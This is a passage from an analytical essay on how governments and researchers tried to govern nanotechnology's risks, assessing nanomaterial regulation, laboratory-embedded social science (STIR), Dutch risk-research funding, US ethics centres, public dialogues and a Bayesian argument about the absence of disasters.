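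Officials had been more confident. In 2008 the European Commission concluded that existing law covered the risks of nanomaterials in principle and that the main task was to apply it better. The EPA's *Nanotechnology under the Toxic Substances Control Act* likewise described TSCA as a "strong framework" for new and existing chemicals. Their best argument is that a separate nanotechnology law would have had to define a category that ranges from sunscreen to battery electrodes, and hazards vary more within that category than its name suggests. The European Union has struggled to agree on a definition even without such a law. The Commission recommended a common one in 2011 and revised it in 2022, but the European Parliament declined to adopt the revision for food, so different laws still use different wording.

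The American record on nanotubes partly supports the officials. The first animal tests appeared in 2004, and by September 2010 the EPA had issued final rules on two nanotubes (*Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes and Single-Walled Carbon Nanotubes; Significant New Use Rules*, 2010). Six years is quick for chemical regulation. The critics have the better case on nanoscale versions of familiar substances. The EPA did not require companies to report these until 2017, and REACH had no specific duties for them until 2020. Existing law was much less adequate for these materials than for nanomaterials it treated as new, which it handled adequately.

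The European duties have since produced less information than lawmakers intended. German authorities reviewed them after five years and found that the data on nanomaterials in the European market were still insufficient, according to the OECD document published in June 2026. Some necessary tests did not exist or did not yet work for nanoforms. The law did not clearly require companies to revise old registrations, and they often failed to do so. ECHA had checked only a few registrations. Companies also struggled to decide which nanoforms were similar enough to group together. A business that buys an ordinary powder and grinds it to the nanoscale does not have to register the result, so regulators may never learn of it.

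Some of these problems need more research. ECHA, for example, reviewed over 1,000 papers to develop a method for grouping nanoforms and was testing it on case studies in 2025. Others involve enforcement or legal drafting, which toxicologists cannot fix. Germany sent its proposals for amending REACH to the Commission, which planned to publish a draft revision by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, Germany's evaluation of nanoscale zinc oxide, a common sunscreen ingredient, had reached a second draft decision.

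## Social scientists and risk analysts placed inside research projects

Regulators of chemicals, cosmetics and food mostly deal with materials that companies already make or are about to make. In the 2003 Act, Congress also tried to influence an earlier stage by asking agencies to integrate societal research with technical research. Erik Fisher, who analysed that clause with Roop Mahajan, developed a way to do this. A social scientist joins a laboratory and discusses research decisions with the researchers as they make them, but leaves the choices to the researchers.

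Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham (2006), in *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, called this approach midstream modulation. "Midstream" is the research stage, after a funder has chosen a project and before a regulator sees a product. "Modulation" means making small adjustments to the research during that stage. Socio-technical integration research (STIR) is the standard procedure that grew out of this approach.

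### How a STIR study works

A study normally lasts about 12 weeks and goes as follows:

1. The social scientist interviews the researchers about their aims, who makes decisions in the laboratory, and any social or ethical side they see to their work.
2. The social scientist then spends several hours a week watching experiments and attending laboratory meetings.
3. About once a week, the social scientist and a researcher work through a current decision using a one-page form called the decision protocol.
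4. The social scientist writes up these discussions and gives them back to the researcher to correct and think about. Some also present their observations to the whole laboratory.
5. At the end, the social scientist repeats the first interview and compares the answers.

The protocol divides a sheet of paper into four boxes. *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (Stavrianakis, 2015) recounts an example from Fisher's own pilot study that he used to teach the protocol to later participants. A doctoral student in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado remarked to Fisher that an experimental material was "messy".

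| Part of the protocol | What goes in it | The messy material |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A situation that calls for a decision | The material is not working well |
| Considerations | Anything that bears on the choice | The laboratory director's design calls for this material, but it has experimental and environmental drawbacks |
| Alternatives | The available courses of action | Keep the material or try another |
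| Outcomes | The option chosen in response | After a few weeks of discussion, the student changes to a material that is better for both the experiment and the environment |

The director had given the student a design that allowed no other material. Filling in the boxes let the student question that instruction, and the new material later led to a new line of research for the whole laboratory.

Many researchers do not think of themselves as making decisions. One laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist on the STIR project, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, at the end of a protocol exercise, a researcher in the same study exclaimed that this really was a decision.

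Fisher's theory is that awareness has to come before deliberate change, and it describes three stages. At first, social factors influence research without anyone paying attention to them. The researcher then notices their influence. In the third stage, which does not always follow, the researcher uses that knowledge to decide differently.

*Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) traced these stages among five researchers at DSM, a Dutch company that makes nutritional products and materials. Managers had stopped one of them, a geneticist, from presenting results at a conference. Through discussions with Flipse, he began to see the commercial reasons for this and decided to lobby for permission to present at the next one. Two months later he had permission and was justifying the talk by saying that the company needed to convince the market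 its process was greener. The case fits the theory, but the decision did not change the product, and Flipse had also raised the matter with the managers, so the geneticist's new arguments may not have been what changed their minds.

### What changed in the laboratories

Fisher's pilot lasted 33 months. According to a summary in *Nanotechnology and Society*, Fisher tried only to make researchers aware that they could change their decisions, yet one of them changed several. The pilot showed that the method could work at least once, with its inventor present throughout. The next question was whether other people could get similar results in 12 weeks.

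The NSF gave about $500,000 for a coordinated set of 20 studies, which the nanotechnology centre at Arizona State University hosted. Ten doctoral students would each study two laboratories in similar fields, usually in different countries. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, their progress report to the NSF, describe several changes:

- **Lab coats.** Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher, questioned a laboratory's safety practices in a talk to its members. After a heated debate, several of them started wearing lab coats again.
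- **Dishwasher detergent.** Paul Ellwood, a management researcher, worked with a scientist who was studying whether nanoparticles in detergent stick to plates. Tests on the wet cycle had found no sticking. The scientist moved to the dry cycle, an idea that had come up in an earlier protocol session, and the results there were much more informative.
- **Nanomaterial waste.** Bastien Miorin, a political science student, discussed waste disposal with a researcher in an environmental engineering laboratory. The researcher called the discussion "a waste of time", but soon stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether to treat them as hazardous.

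Of these cases, the detergent study shows the clearest change in research direction. But the change might have happened without Ellwood, because a scientist who has found nothing on the wet cycle has an obvious reason to try the dry one. The waste case is closer to the purpose of the 2003 Act, because it concerned a nanomaterial and where it might end up. But the laboratory could not settle whether the material counted as hazardous waste, and Miorin and the researcher concluded that such discussions can expose gaps in policy that a laboratory cannot fill alone.

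The project grew to 30 studies in 13 countries. Many host laboratories worked in fields other than nanotechnology, such as genetics, synthetic biology or neuroscience, and Schuurbiers's two studies were both in biology. The results are therefore better evidence about whether social scientists can influence laboratory work in general than about how much they changed nanotechnology.

The project's final report, which the grants database Grantome reproduces, gives overall results. In 93% of the studies, researchers came to see their work differently. In 83% they discussed values more, and in 66% they adjusted laboratory procedures or research directions. The social scientists could choose how closely to follow the protocol, and the reported percentages imply these numbers:

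| Use of the protocol to structure discussions | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that the protocol caused the changes. A friendly laboratory with time to spare would have made regular sessions easier to hold, and might also have been more willing to change. Social scientists who wrote down decisions every week also had a better chance of noticing when one changed. A fair test would have assigned the protocol to some laboratories at random and had someone else record the results.

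The 66% figure is also weak evidence of how important the changes were or whether they made the research safer. Fisher reports that one laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours and another found a new approach to a failed experiment. Such gains help explain why laboratories welcomed their visitors, but a good technical consultant might have produced them too.

The studies were cheap. The NSF grant came to about $17,000 per study, although other funders contributed to some. American agencies reported spending about 180 times the whole grant on environmental, health and safety (EHS) research in 2010. A modest effect might therefore justify the cost of the studies if it lasted.

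### Schuurbiers's eight doctoral students

*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) gives one of the fullest accounts of a STIR study. Schuurbiers worked with four pairs of doctoral students in molecular biology, two at Delft University of Technology in autumn 2008 and two at Arizona State University in spring 2009. One member of each pair met him regularly for 12 weeks, while the other served as a control and took part only in the opening and closing interviews.

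Schuurbiers distinguished first-order learning, in which researchers get better at reaching their existing goals, from second-order learning, in which they question the goals and assumptions themselves. In examples of first-order learning, one student found a calculation error after having to explain past work, and another realised how many lines of research he was trying to pursue at once.

His best example of the second kind concerns a student who had to choose between putting a human gene and a mouse gene into a micro-organism. The student had discussed only technical matters with his supervisors, such as how well each gene's product would work and whether the materials were available. In a protocol meeting, he admitted to a moral reservation about putting "a piece of human" into a micro-organism. He and Schuurbiers then discussed public concern about genetic engineering and different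 theories of ethics.

But the student had already chosen the mouse gene by then. The discussion brought out a reason he had not given his supervisors, but it did not change the decision. Schuurbiers accepted that observable changes in practice were not the main value of such conversations.

The return of lab coats is better evidence of an effect on behaviour. Schuurbiers had noticed that some researchers wore two pairs of gloves to keep a toxic chemical off their skin, then opened cupboards without taking off the outer glove. He mentioned this at his last laboratory meeting. A few days later, a researcher told him, unprompted, that several people were wearing their coats again and that the talk had led him to do so. Safety rules already required coats, but hardly anyone had followed them. The timing and the researcher's explanation make it likely that Schuurbiers's visit caused the change,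 at least for a while.

The control group adds much less than it could have. Schuurbiers quotes the controls on whether research benefits society, but only from their first interviews. He does not compare how the two groups' answers changed over the 12 weeks, so we cannot tell from the article how much students would have learned from three more months of doctoral work alone. Even if he had, only a very large difference would have been convincing with four students in each group.

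Fisher and Guston report that, a year and a half after the second study, the director of the host laboratory said some changes had "stuck", but only those related to a student's own research motivations. This is one person's recollection, but if it is right, the method is least likely to have a lasting effect when safety or the public interest conflicts with what a researcher wants to do, which is when outside influence is most needed.

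### Why the changes were small

The recorded changes affected safety habits and experimental technique more than research goals. One reason is that most participants were junior. A doctoral student can put on a lab coat or try a different material, but usually cannot decide what the laboratory studies or who pays for it. The rare discussion of goals involved someone more senior. When the philosopher Federica Lucivero told one group that it was justifying its work with two contradictory visions, the group's director suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the research agenda. Fisher and Guston do not report that the group did so.

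Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, made a broader version of this point in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (2011). He admired Schuurbiers's work but argued that funders, companies and expected users shape research before it reaches the laboratory. More thoughtful scientists may not be enough to change a technology's direction unless these groups also examine their assumptions. Wynne also asked whether the effects of Schuurbiers's work would last.

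Wynne's counterexample was crop research in Britain. After years of public conflict over genetically modified crops, in which protesters destroyed field trials, the main public funder of plant science reviewed its priorities. In 2004 its expert panel called for more research on crops without transferred genes, and in 2007 a new funding programme began to make that change. Wynne had helped produce research on public attitudes that informed the review, so he was not a neutral observer. Still, a funder can redirect many laboratories at once, which none of the STIR students could do.

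Stavrianakis, an anthropologist who carried out STIR studies himself, had a different objection. He thought the method led social scientists to reflect scientists' existing aims back to them. In a laboratory in Basel, he used the protocol with a researcher who was developing a way to manufacture an antibiotic. The project's justification was that it could save lives as bacteria became resistant to other drugs. When they discussed drug companies' lack of investment, the researcher suggested approaching cosmetics companies as well, because the drug also worked against acne. The researcher saw no conflict between the two purposes, and nothing in the protocol required Stavrianakis to challenge him.

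Schuurbiers also recognised that a social scientist is a guest who depends on the laboratory's goodwill, and so cannot press criticism far enough to spoil the relationship. If the two sides strongly disagree about what is right, the guest has no authority to insist.

Fisher had doubts too. Stavrianakis reports that at a project workshop in 2010, Fisher told Schuurbiers that his presentation had not shown second-order learning, although his written account had been convincing. Fisher wanted to know whether the discussion of the mouse gene had led to anything. "If there are consequences, I care," he said. He also worried that the project might only be helping science do slightly better what it already did.

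Defenders of the method answer the charge that it is too gentle by arguing that small practical gains earn the trust needed for harder discussions. Schuurbiers found that students became willing to discuss wider questions after the conversations had helped with their own work. Fisher told his students that attempts to direct science from outside had been ineffective, and scientists who fear an ethics inspector may not talk openly. The defenders' argument is plausible, but the records contain few cases in which the harder discussions then changed a project's aims.

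Another concern is that the people who ran the studies also judged their success. Fisher designed the protocol, led the project and wrote its final report, while the students both intervened in laboratories and recorded what changed. The hosts did have chances to disagree. Three laboratory directors published a letter in *Nature* with Fisher, and nine laboratory members presented with the social scientists at a workshop in Washington. Their support makes it unlikely that the changes were invented. But hosts who enjoyed taking part were also the most likely to sign letters and travel to workshops, and even an honest participant may be wrong about why a habit changed.

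The standard of success has also become more demanding. In *Mapping the Integrative Field*, a 2015 review of this and similar methods, Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues wrote that successful integration "demonstrably changes technical practice". Greater awareness alone does not meet that standard. The examples of the lab coats and the messy material meet it, but the conversation about the mouse gene does not. But the standard does not require a change to last or to benefit anyone outside the laboratory.

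### A recent study in Germany

Later work has done little to fix these weaknesses. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) used STIR with early-career scientists on a large German project about the airborne spread of the coronavirus and ways to clean the air. The study began with five participants, one of whom left after five weeks because of time pressure. The other four completed the interviews and weekly exercises between September 2023 and February 2024, some of them taking part mostly online.

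One participant at first described public communication as time taken from the laboratory, but by week 12 found the public's response encouraging and planned to present results at an open day. Another began looking for ways to make a product cheaper. A third went beyond a change of attitude and redistributed project money within a research group.

The study carefully describes four people, but it had no control group, so it cannot show what they would have done without the weekly meetings. Fisher was again one of the researchers. Yaddanapudi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe lasting effects or cleanly separate STIR's influence from ordinary professional development. They also warn that the person asking the questions may steer the conversation towards topics that seem likely to produce reflection. After nearly two decades of such studies, a randomised comparison of laboratories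 would be more informative than another small set of interviews.

### A fixed share for risk research in the Netherlands

The Dutch government instead made risk research a condition of investment. In January 2011, Joop Atsma, the state secretary for infrastructure and the environment, announced that joint public and private investments in nanotechnology must devote at least 15% of the money to risk analysis (Bergeson 2011, *The Netherlands Will Require Nanotechnology Development to Include Investment in Risk Analysis*). The rule covered €80 million that the previous government had approved and an equal amount from companies, so at least €24 million of the €160 million total would go to risk analysis.

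This was a large share by international standards. According to a dossier from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, several governments and the European Union's research departments had proposed between 5% and 15% for research accompanying nanotechnology's development. American agencies spent about 4% on environmental, health and safety research.

NanoNextNL, a consortium of Dutch companies, universities and research institutes, put the idea into practice under the name "risk analysis and technology assessment", or RATA. Risk analysis covers harm to people and the environment, and technology assessment covers wider effects on society, so the Dutch share is not directly comparable with the American one. One of the consortium's ten research themes was devoted to RATA and included both toxicology and social research. The consortium also taught RATA to doctoral students in its technical projects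 and encouraged them to write about it in their theses.

Unlike the social scientists in STIR, risk specialists under this arrangement had their own budget, so they did not depend on finding a laboratory willing to host them. They could also run experiments on a material's toxicity, which social scientists following a protocol could not do. But a fixed share of funding guarantees only that researchers will study risk, not that their work will change the technology. An engineer can take a course on risk and add a chapter about it to a thesis without changing the device the thesis describes.

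*Risk analysis and technology assessment in support of technology development* (Van Wezel, van Lente and van de Sandt, 2018) describes how the NanoNextNL consortium tried to bring RATA into its projects. Its co-authors included people from the consortium and from the Dutch public health institute. The paper is a useful account of how to organise such work, but it does not test whether the projects would have produced different technologies without it. Testing that would require following individual design decisions and comparing them with those in similar projects that had no RATA requirement.

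The consortium's funding was also temporary. The 15% rule secured money for risk research only while the programme was running, so its organisers had to find another way to pay for that work afterwards. NanoNextNL (2016) planned to discuss options for RATA facilities with the health ministry and to seek co-financing from the European Union.

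## Ethics centres and public dialogues

The best-known US investments in social research went to two university centres, rather than to work inside a technology programme as under the Dutch rule. In 2005 the NSF chose Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, each to host a Center for Nanotechnology in Society. Their first five-year grants were $6.2 million and $5 million respectively, according to Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology*. The NSF later renewed both, with $6.5 million for Arizona State (announced in the university's *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*) and almost $6.1 million for UC Santa Barbara. By the time the funding ended in 2016, the two centres together had received about $23.8 million, or a little over $2 million a year.

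### What the centres set out to do

In its award abstract, on Grantome, the Arizona centre proposed to test whether more social learning inside research institutions can steer nanotechnology towards socially desirable goals, a very large question for an award of that size. Guston directed the centre, which used real-time technology assessment to pursue anticipatory governance.

CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* (2012) shows what this meant in practice:

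- **Foresight:** researchers tracked patents and publications, and wrote scenarios about products that nanotechnology might make possible.
- **Engagement:** they surveyed the public and scientists, and organised forums, informal talks and museum activities.
- **Integration:** they taught and worked with natural scientists, including through the STIR studies in laboratories.

Santa Barbara did more conventional research. One group studied how people perceive nanotechnology's risks, another its place in the global economy, and a third its history. Its members also tried to reach officials directly, and UC Santa Barbara's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment* lists testimony to Congress and federal agencies alongside nearly 400 publications, 1,200 talks and 200 trainees. The centre had found that people in the nanomaterials industry thought the risks fairly high but strongly disliked regulation,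 so in a closing recommendation on workers it concluded that the government probably needed to act. The advice was clear and went to people who could follow it, but OSHA still has no nanotube limit.

Researchers also produced findings that might have changed governments' reasons for funding this work. Officials feared another controversy like the one over GM crops and expected toxic risks to trigger it. *The larger world of nano* (Mody, 2008) describes a 2007 survey, led by researchers who worked with the Arizona centre, that compared 1,015 American adults with 363 leading nanoscientists. The scientists were more worried than the public about new health problems (30% to 20%). The public was more worried about lost privacy (44% to 30%) and far more worried about lost jobs (38% to 6%).

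Mody, a historian, argued that opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops had come mostly from distrust of companies and regulators, so more toxicology would do little to prevent a backlash against nanotechnology. This was a useful correction to the GM analogy, but it did not show which dangers were real.

### How the Arizona centre assessed its influence

Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *Research Network Emergence*, tried to measure the Arizona centre's effect on its field. They searched two large databases for work on the social side of nanotechnology published between 1990 and March 2013. After removing unrelated papers, they had 1,760 publications. They linked 292 of these to the centre, including some by people who had used its data or ideas but received no funding from it.

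The centre produced 292 of the 1,760 papers in the set, or 16.6%, and its papers drew 14% of all citations to the set. On these figures, they drew fewer citations than their number would predict. Youtie and colleagues say they drew almost a third more, which would be true only if the centre's share of papers were between 10% and 11%. They give the share as "more than 10%" at one point but do not explain the difference. The citation count also includes the centre's researchers citing themselves.

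The evidence on collaboration is better. Among 467 authors with at least two publications, the centre's senior members had an average of 7.3 links to co-authors, compared with 2.0 for people outside the centre. The senior members had become a hub, but most authors in the field still did not belong to any connected group.

Articles in the physical and biological sciences made up 35% of the citations to the centre's papers, so its work was reaching scientists. But a scientist can cite a paper on public opinion in an introduction without changing the experiment, so the assessment's surveys and interviews are better evidence of whether the centre's work shaped the technology.

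In April and May 2013 the assessors sent a questionnaire to all 798 people in the centre's database, which included anyone who had attended a single event. Youtie and colleagues report 440 respondents and a response rate of 51.3%, but 440 of 798 is 55.1%, and a rate of 51.3% would mean about 409 respondents. The error is too small to affect the main findings. A bigger problem is that the assessors chose their 80 interviewees from people who had been active with the centre for more than a year and were therefore likely to think well of it.

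Participants said that the centre's concepts had influenced them more than its skills or methods had. In one case, environmental scientists studying where nanoparticles end up decided to name consumer products that children were likely to eat. This may be a real change in research direction, but it would not appear in a citation count because the scientists' paper did not cite the centre. One of the researchers began an account of the group's interest in society with "I don't know if it's CNS", so even someone involved was unsure whether the centre had caused the change.

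Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues (2019) make a broader case for the centre in *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering*. They argue that natural scientists who work closely with social scientists become better able to reflect on social concerns and respond to them, which makes research systems more "socially robust". The centre's 2011–12 annual report likewise lists as an achievement that contact between the two groups could lead to more reflective decisions. But laboratories can become more reflective without changing which materials they make or how they make them.

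The people who made these assessments were also close to the centre. Guston co-wrote the Radatz paper, Youtie helped lead the centre, and the centre's NSF grant paid for the citation study. Youtie and colleagues say they cannot establish beyond question that the centre caused even the research network to form. There is fairly good evidence that the money helped build a field of research, but the evidence that this field changed nanotechnology is mostly participants' recollections.

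### Ethics papers that scientists could not easily use

The papers themselves may have been part of the trouble. In *Specificity and Engagement*, Shumpert, Wolfe and colleagues (2014) reviewed 91 ELSI publications on nanotechnology from 2003 to 2010. They started with 13 by leading scholars and used these to find others. They recorded whether each publication distinguished between nanotechnologies and whether it discussed particular uses.

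About 64% treated nanotechnology as a single thing, and another 26% mentioned several kinds without separating them. Only 10% discussed particular materials or technologies, such as carbon nanotubes or nanosensors. Over 81% did not tie their concerns to any particular use. Yet whether there is a problem can depend on these details. A scientist told Shumpert's group that hospitals had readily accepted iron oxide nanomaterials for disinfecting equipment but rejected them for uses where they might touch a patient's body.

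The group also interviewed 17 scientists at a nanoscale materials centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Most said societal concerns did not come up in their daily work and that other people would deal with them later, as products approached the market. When the interviewers asked about such concerns, the scientists typically paused and named just one, such as public perception or health.

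More specific papers might not have changed what the scientists did. Shumpert and colleagues did not test this by giving scientists both more and less specific papers, and people doing such basic research may have had little use for either. The study's best-supported finding is that most of the literature gave laboratories nothing definite to act on. Shumpert's group, ELSI researchers themselves, ended by asking their colleagues exactly what they wanted scientists to do.

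### Seventy-four citizens on human enhancement

Another approach was to hold public dialogues, in which lay people would tell officials and scientists what they wanted from the technology. The 2003 Act had recommended citizens' panels and consensus conferences, and in March 2008 the Arizona centre and its partners held one nationwide.

According to *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008), the forum's organisers recruited 74 people at six sites across the country through newspaper and internet advertisements and paid each $500. Participants read a 61-page briefing, met locally for a weekend, and then joined people from the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts. In a final weekend, each site wrote recommendations that all its members could support.

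The subject was human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to extend people's abilities. The briefing included fictional scenes to help participants think about it. One described a brain implant that feeds information to its owner at night, and another described a system that identifies people from DNA in sewage. Scientists had checked that the scenes were technically plausible.

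All six groups were concerned about whether regulation would be effective. Five wanted research money to go to treating disease ahead of enhancement, and five wanted fair access to the new technologies. Hamlett and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire before and after the forum.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks | 82% | 66% |
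| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about them | 98% | 98% |
| Wanted government to guarantee access if the average American could not afford enhancement | 57% | 63% |
| Average support for government research spending on enhancement, from 1 to 11 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Average number of correct answers to six factual questions | 4.0 | 5.3 |

These figures show that lay people can learn about an unfamiliar technology and become more cautious without turning against it. They are weaker evidence of what Americans in general would conclude, because participants volunteered and 41% called themselves liberal, compared with 25% nationally. Everyone read the same briefing, and no comparison group read it without the discussions, so it is hard to separate the effect of reading from the effect of discussion.

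The forum had no formal connection to any government decision. *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later account, questions whether the recommendations could affect policy. In March 2009, researchers presented them to a group of members of Congress interested in nanotechnology, and the Colorado participants wrote an open letter to their representatives. By the end of the forum, participants felt more able to discuss such questions but less confident that their opinions could affect political outcomes.

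### A dialogue before a funding decision

A British dialogue in the same year could inform a funding decision. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's main funder of nanotechnology research, planned to spend £15 million on nanotechnology for healthcare and needed to narrow the field to one or two areas. *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology*, a post written before the council chose, mentions a plan to ask the public, so it is less likely that the council added the dialogue afterwards to justify its choice.

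A consultancy held workshops where members of the public discussed six possible areas. Richard Jones, a physicist who advised the council and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, reported the results in *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008). Participants ranked prevention and early diagnosis first, and better targeting of drugs for serious diseases second. They had the most misgivings about "theranostics", devices that would diagnose a patient and deliver treatment automatically.

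The participants' reasons were more informative than their ranking. They preferred technologies that gave patients more control over their health, and they thought a device that made its own treatment decisions would take control away. They wanted public money to produce public benefit, but they did not object to companies as such. They thought extreme caution could make the field stagnate, so they did not ask for it.

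In June 2008 the council announced a call for proposals on diagnostics and targeted drug delivery, the two areas the public had ranked highest. That August, Corbyn (2008) reported in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* that the council had declined to fund some research largely because of public objections. A week later Liam Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, objected to that account in *Hang on a nanosecond!* (Blackwell, 2008). He wrote that the dialogue had contributed to the choice alongside advice from researchers and users, and that the council still accepted theranostics proposals through its other funding.

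Blackwell's correction narrows the claim but strengthens the evidence for the narrower version, because the funder confirmed that it had used the public's views to set priorities for this call. It is harder to know whether the council would have chosen differently without those views. Jones told Corbyn that scientists had been "really excited" about theranostics and that the dialogue had raised something "not obvious", which suggests that theranostics would otherwise have had a better chance. However, researchers, doctors and companies also advised on the choice, and diagnosis and drug delivery were not unusual priorities. Neither Jones nor Blackwell explained how much weight the council gave each group's advice.

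Blackwell also promised to give applicants and reviewers information about the public's concerns, so that they could influence the projects as well as the topics. Jack Stilgoe of the think-tank Demos told Corbyn that the real test would be how different the projects were. The accounts by Jones, Corbyn and Blackwell all appeared too early to show this.

Even so, the British dialogue probably shaped research more than the American forum, which involved at least as much careful discussion. The council that held the money had commissioned the dialogue, and the public chose among six real options while the decision was still open. This arrangement was not cheap, and Jones did not expect the council to repeat it for every call. It also seems to have been unusual. Emery, Mulder and Frewer (2014), in *Maximizing the policy impacts of Public Engagement*, noted that there was little published evidence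 that public engagement affected science policy. They thought this could mean either that it seldom did or that researchers lacked good ways to detect its effects.

### Nordmann's objection to imagined futures

The brain implant in the American briefing is the kind of example that worried Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of science. In a 2007 article, *If and Then*, Nordmann criticised what he called speculative nanoethics, in which an ethicist supposes that a technology might be possible and then describes a consequence that seems to demand attention now. The ethicist drops the "if" along the way and treats an imagined technology as a present problem. For example, someone might suppose that implants could teach people in their sleep, then argue about whether health insurers should pay for them.

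Nordmann argued that people have limited time for ethical reflection, and that time spent on remote possibilities is unavailable for existing research and products. Speculation can also help a technology's promoters. A critic who debates the ethics of a miraculous device accepts, for the sake of argument, that it will work, and so gives the promoters' claims more credibility than they may deserve.

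The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation was the wrong thing to criticise. She argued that the attention a problem deserves should depend on what is at stake, so a distant problem may sometimes deserve more than a current one. She also argued that a ban on speculation would leave science without ethical guidance about its direction. Her reply is persuasive in principle, but it gives no way to judge the stakes when the technology's feasibility is in doubt.

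Guston answered that anticipation differs from prediction. In a 2014 article on anticipatory governance, he compared it to physical exercise, which prepares people for tasks they cannot foresee. On this view, a scenario can be useful even if the future it describes never arrives, because discussing it gives scientists and citizens practice in noticing choices. His colleague Cynthia Selin, who worked on the scenes, emphasised plausibility. Asking scientists whether a scene could happen, and why, brings the discussion back to what their laboratories are doing now.

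Armin Grunwald, who directed technology assessment for the German parliament, took a position between the two sides in 2010. He thought speculative debates could clarify concepts and values but should not be mistaken for advice on what to fund or regulate.

The American forum gives Guston some support. Its participants read about brain chips and proposed measures that officials could have acted on at the time, such as strengthening the Food and Drug Administration and putting treatment before enhancement. Shumpert's review also suggests that Nordmann's target was a small part of the field, since human enhancement made up only 1.5% of the societal issues it recorded. But workplace hazards, a present problem, made up only 4.4%, so scholars who avoided speculation were not necessarily studying conditions in factories.

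Nordmann has the stronger argument about influence. The British participants discussed options that a funder was about to choose between, and the funder used what they said. If imagining futures prepares people for later decisions, as Guston argued, the benefit should eventually show up in those decisions. The assessments of the Arizona centre found people who used its concepts, but did not compare their later decisions with those of people who had never practised imagining futures.

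### What outlasted the centres

After the federal money ended, parts of the Arizona centre's work continued elsewhere. NISE Net, an American network for science museums, had used the Arizona centre's material to add social questions to museum activities, and two of the centre's staff set up a new centre for engagement and training. Many former students of the Santa Barbara centre went into universities, government agencies and companies.

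Their connection to the nanotechnology programme weakened. In July 2024 the programme's National Nanotechnology Coordination Office invited ten social scientists to a workshop in Washington. Few of them specialised in nanotechnology, according to the office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024). The organisers had wanted new people, but they also aimed to reinvigorate the network linking the programme to social science. They noted that scholars had since applied methods from the nanotechnology years to synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

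The most substantial legacy was a change in how some European funders treated research in general. They took up responsible innovation, an approach in which funders and researchers consider the wider effects of a project early enough to change it. The European Commission issued a voluntary code of conduct for nanotechnology research in 2008, and later made responsible research and innovation a theme of Horizon 2020, its 2014–2020 research programme.

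In Britain, the EPSRC piloted responsible innovation in the terms of a major funding call for nanoscience projects on capturing and using carbon dioxide (EPSRC, 2010). Applicants had to submit a register of the possible environmental, health, social and ethical risks of their research. They completed it cautiously, mostly listing dangers to the researchers' own health from nanomaterials. In 2013 the council adopted a general policy that asks researchers to anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on its purposes, engage with others and act on what they learn.

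The American centres deserve only part of the credit for this. Guston had argued for university centres for responsible innovation from 2004, but European scholars interviewed for Youtie and colleagues' study said the Arizona centre had mattered to them mainly as a large working example of ideas they already held. Dutch researchers had developed an earlier form of technology assessment in the 1990s. The University of Exeter's *Responsible innovation* credits Richard Owen, who led the carbon dioxide pilot, with policy changes at the EPSRC, at another British funder and at the European Commission. A university has an interest in making such claims, but Owen worked closely with the EPSRC, so the claim about its policy is credible.

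The policy had less effect on the people doing the research. *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation* (Owen, Pansera and colleagues, 2021) found that the approach was well established inside the council even before the 2013 policy, but that university researchers had adopted it only to a limited extent. Owen and a co-author had helped to design the policy, so they had little reason to understate its success. The paper attributes the limited uptake partly to researchers' existing ideas about their responsibilities, much as Shumpert's group had found at Oak Ridge.

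## What would have happened without the money

About twenty-five years after governments began their nanotechnology programmes, nobody has traced an epidemic or a mass poisoning to an engineered nanomaterial. To credit early risk research for this, we would need to know how likely a disaster would have been without it.

### Why the absence of a disaster is weak evidence

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk programme works and that it does not, where "works" means that it cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to 2%. These numbers are invented. The probability of seeing no disaster is then 0.98 if the programme works and 0.90 if it does not. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the programme works, given that no disaster has happened:

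(0.98 × 0.50) ÷ (0.98 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.49 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.52

The years without a disaster have raised the estimate from 50% to 52%, because a disaster was unlikely either way. At this rate, reaching 90% would take about 26 independent technologies, each with a similar programme and no disaster. A disaster would have changed the estimate much more, lowering it to about 17%.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous the technology was. If the chance of a disaster without a working programme had been 70%, the same years without a disaster would have raised the estimate to about 77%. So anyone who argues from the absence of disaster is mostly relying on a prior belief that nanomaterials were very dangerous.

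Diseases that take decades to appear weaken the argument further. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, give an average of about 40 years between first exposure to asbestos and mesothelioma, and 20 to 25 years for lung cancer. Few people have worked with nanotubes for that long. If the chance of no visible disaster by now was 99.5% with a working programme and 98% without one, the absence of a disaster would raise the estimate only from 50% to 50.4%.

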